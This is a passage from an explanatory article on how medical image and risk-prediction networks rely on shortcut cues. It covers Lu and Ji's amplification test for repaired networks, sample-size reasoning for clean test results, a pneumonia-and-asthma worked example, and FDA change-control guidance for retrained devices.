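Most of the benchmarks Lu and Ji used are non-medical photographs: birds whose type correlates with a land or water background (Waterbirds), celebrities whose hair colour correlates with gender (CelebA), and dogs whose size correlates with being indoors or outdoors. The researchers tested seven repairs, plus a network retrained from a common starting point on balanced data.

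The repairs hardly changed how accurately a simple classifier could detect the cue in the network. On Waterbirds, the classifier identified the background within each type of bird with 85.0% accuracy in the unrepaired network and 84.6% on average in the repaired ones. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Reviving the shortcut, however, revealed large differences. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after amplifying.

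| Training | Birds | Celebrities | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no repair | 12% → 5% | 37% → 14% | 33% → 2% |
| Retraining on balanced data | 50% → 47% | 81% → 78% | 77% → 75% |
| Focusing on the group with the largest error | 64% → 55% | 83% → 59% | 86% → 75% |
| Penalising readability of the cue | 39% → 11% | 82% → 46% | 71% → 34% |
| Weakening the weights most tied to the cue | 37% → 17% | 81% → 33% | 65% → 44% |

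On the celebrity photographs, the four repairs score between 81% and 83% before amplifying and between 33% and 78% afterwards. A developer who had only the worst-group accuracies would have had no reason to prefer one repair over another.

A small drop in accuracy isn't enough reason to recommend a network. The unrepaired bird network lost only 7 points because its accuracy started at just 12%. The balanced network also lost little, but it initially classified only half of its worst group correctly, possibly because the training data had only 56 photographs of water birds on land. A different repair, retraining only the last layer, reached 81% on the birds.

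(The published results for that repair on the birds don't fit together after amplifying. Worst-group accuracy is 72%, yet the network gets 55% of the birds on misleading backgrounds wrong. If so, at least one group must have an accuracy below 45%.)

Lu and Ji also amplified random directions, which lowered worst-group accuracy by about a point at most on average, compared with 17 to 32 points for the estimated direction. The effect therefore isn't just general damage to the model's internal numbers. But its size depends heavily on the settings. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 32 points when they added twice the distance from the average, and by 4 points when they added a quarter of it. The test is therefore better for comparing repairs under the same settings than for declaring any one safe.

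The only medical result is for skin photographs. Lu and Ji added date stamps to the training images, more often to melanomas, so that a stamp suggested cancer. They then tested every image with and without a stamp. When they amplified the stamp direction, the network retrained on balanced data remained largely stable. Worst-group accuracy fell by 31.8 points in the network with only its last layer retrained, and by 17.9 points in the one with the tied weights weakened. Other repaired networks erred mainly by diagnosing melanoma in more of the stamped images of other lesions. Because the stamps were added artificially, like the black circles in the earlier skin-cancer tests, the result may not apply to band-aids or ink.

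A network that fails the test may not be harming patients now, since nothing in ordinary use triples the strength of a cue inside it. But a new camera or a later update could strengthen the cue in a similar way. Passing the test rules out reviving the shortcut along one straight direction near the end of the network, though Lu and Ji point out that a nonlinear method might still bring it back.

The test was also tried as a repair, by retraining the last layer on both normal and amplified numbers. This removed most of the weakness in the network trained with the readability penalty. But on the celebrity photographs, that network's worst-group accuracy without amplification fell from 82% to 51%.

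### How many patients are enough

Suppose a hospital tests 300 relevant patients and the shortcut causes no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n patients without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so 30 patients give a limit of about 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

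Only patients in whom the failure could occur count towards the 300. If the failure is missing a pneumothorax that has no drain, and 1% of X-rays show one, a test on 3,000 X-rays contains about 30 relevant patients, so its limit is 10%. The patients must also resemble those on whom the hospital will use the model, and several X-rays of the same person count as one patient.

An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate can still be too high. At a hospital that sees 1,000 relevant patients a year, that limit allows for up to ten failures a year. The limit also applies only to the failure tested, so 300 clean results with drains don't show whether the model relies on the scanner.

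Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence that the repair worked. If a developer trains 20 networks that each fail in 1% of patients, and they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes the test. The developer then needs to confirm that network's result in new patients.

### New hospitals, silent use and monitoring

The tests so far only work if someone has already named the suspect cue. Testing at a new hospital can expose cues that nobody has thought of, but only if those cues are related to the disease differently there. A network that detects drains instead of the disease may still do well, because doctors at the new hospital use drains too. The most useful hospital is one where the suspect cue goes with the disease less often, or not at all. A drop in performance there could also come from different patients or a different way of recording the diagnosis,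 so testers should then change the cue itself and check whether the predictions change.

In silent prospective use, the model scores current patients but clinicians don't see the scores. The model can use only the information available at that moment, and its advice can't affect the outcomes. Wong and colleagues used a variation of this test, leaving the old Epic sepsis model running silently behind the new one. They also found practical differences that an AUROC would not show. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Among the cases the new version caught, its typical lead over the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

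Monitoring after release is the only test of what happens once doctors act on the scores. It can reveal harm from a new scanner or a changed ward routine years after release. The hospital should keep tracking the groups in which the old shortcut failed and repeat the cue test after every retraining, because a different random seed can change the result. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has affected patients, and it can miss one if doctors' responses to the scores change outcomes in ways that make the predictions look accurate.

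### A pneumonia network without asthma

Suppose a hospital retrains the 1990s pneumonia network without the asthma column and also removes asthma from the count of diseases. The hospital's records still show who had asthma, so it can use that information in the tests. For comparison, it trains another network only on patients without asthma.

| Test | What the hospital does | What would count against the repair |
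| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | Scores patients with asthma on both networks | The retrained network gives lower risks |
| Changing the cue | Adds wheezing and other signs of asthma to patients' records | The predicted risk falls |
| Reading | Tries to identify asthma from the internal numbers | Very little, since wheezing alone may reveal it |
| Reviving | Amplifies the asthma direction | Patients move from "admit" to "send home" |
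| New hospitals | Repeats the group and cue tests on other hospitals' records | The same results as in those tests |
| Silent use | Lists the patients with asthma whom the network would send home | Doctors judge many of them too sick to go |
| Monitoring | Counts deaths and return visits after patients go home | Patients with asthma do worse than similar patients without it |

The group test uses a comparison network because testing against recorded deaths would give the wrong result. In the earlier invented example, patients with asthma had a 5% risk of dying in intensive care, and the repaired model predicted 8%. Measured against the records, the repair made the model less accurate. A prediction of 5% would match the records, but it would suggest that the network had inferred asthma from other columns.

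The comparison network avoids this because it was trained without patients with asthma. In the wheezing example, refitting without the asthma column gave a wheezing patient a score of −0.14, while a model trained only on patients without asthma would give +0.10. The hospital would know from the 0.24 gap that the refitted model was using wheezing as a proxy for asthma.

The hospital has to change the proxies for asthma, because the network no longer receives the asthma entry and changing it can't affect the prediction. A doctor has to make sure that the altered records are plausible. If the hospital does this for 300 randomly chosen patients whom the network would admit, and the recommendation doesn't change to "send home" for any of them, the rate of such changes is below about 1%. This is useful to know about the network's recommendations, but it doesn't show how many patients would die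 if the hospital followed them.

### The risk that no record contains

The hospital still doesn't know how likely a patient with asthma is to die if sent home. Its records can't show this because it admitted all those patients. Other hospitals' records have the same gap if their doctors also admit such patients. Silent use doesn't measure the risk either, since the patients whom the network would have sent home still get their usual care. Monitoring would eventually measure it, but only if these patients were sent home.

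A causal analysis could help if some hospital had sent home comparable patients with asthma and pneumonia and had records for, say, 1,000 of them.

| Pneumonia | Sent home | Died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Severe | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) |

Going home looks fairly safe at 4.8%, but mostly because doctors chose patients with mild disease. If 80% of the patients they *admitted* had severe pneumonia, the estimated risk of sending that group home is

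0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%.

This calculation assumes that, at the same severity, the patients who went home were otherwise like those who stayed. If doctors kept the ones who looked worst in ways they didn't record, the true risk is higher than 24.4%. If no patient with severe disease had gone home, an analyst would have to guess the 30% figure. The original pneumonia data have the same gap for every patient, so no statistical method could recover the answer from them.

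A trial could replace some of these assumptions with evidence. Randomly sending severely ill people home would be unethical, as Cooper and colleagues said, but researchers could randomise only patients for whom doctors consider both admission and discharge reasonable. That would give a trustworthy estimate of the risk at home for those patients, though not for someone having a severe asthma attack.

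Another design would randomise the wards or weeks in which doctors see the network's recommendation, while leaving all doctors free to decide. Comparing deaths and return visits would show whether using the network helps, which is what the hospital most needs to know. But if doctors always overruled the network's scores for patients with asthma, the comparison would reveal little about those scores.

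### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that legally qualifies as a device. A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily be such a change.

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer avoid a new application for each update. The manufacturer describes future changes in the plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Like the December 2024 version, it recommends a plan with three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

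The 2024 text recommends that manufacturers set acceptance criteria beforehand, keep test data away from the developers, and compare the changed device with both the original and the current version. If a change fails its criteria and they can't resolve the failure, they should record the failure and not release the change. They should also describe how they will monitor the device in use and whether they can return to an earlier version.

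These are recommendations, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizing it. One of the guidance's examples is software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive care. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within an agreed margin. If the retrained model can also predict deterioration in advance and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, the manufacturer has to apply to the FDA again.

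The guidance doesn't call for proof that a specific shortcut is gone, but some of its questions could lead manufacturers to test for one. These include which "challenging cases" and high-risk subgroups they will evaluate, and how they will deal with biases caused by past unequal access to treatment. A manufacturer could answer with a worst-group test or a cue test, or with more general measures of accuracy.

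Poorly chosen criteria could block a good repair. If the pneumonia network had a plan requiring every new version to match the old AUROC, a version without the asthma shortcut would probably fail, because the shortcut improves predictions for patients who received intensive care. The manufacturer would need a separate criterion for the shortcut, such as no switches to "send home" among 300 patients. If nobody knew about the shortcut when writing the plan, removing it probably isn't among the planned changes, and the manufacturer may have to submit a new application.

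The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices deals with shortcuts more directly. The FDA warns that a model can learn from a ruler in melanoma photographs, or from the scanner if all the sick patients were scanned on the same one. It adds that such errors are particularly hard to find when the test data contain the same cue. The draft recommends analysing subgroups and, in general, testing on data from sites that didn't supply the training data. It says that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. These recommendations correspond to the group and new-hospital tests, which would help detect a model's reliance on the scanner but could miss its reliance on the drains.

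The rules are still developing. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. An international forum of device regulators has also posted guidance on change control plans for software, meant to align national rules, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

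Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a regulatory framework for models developed and used in academic medical centres. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.
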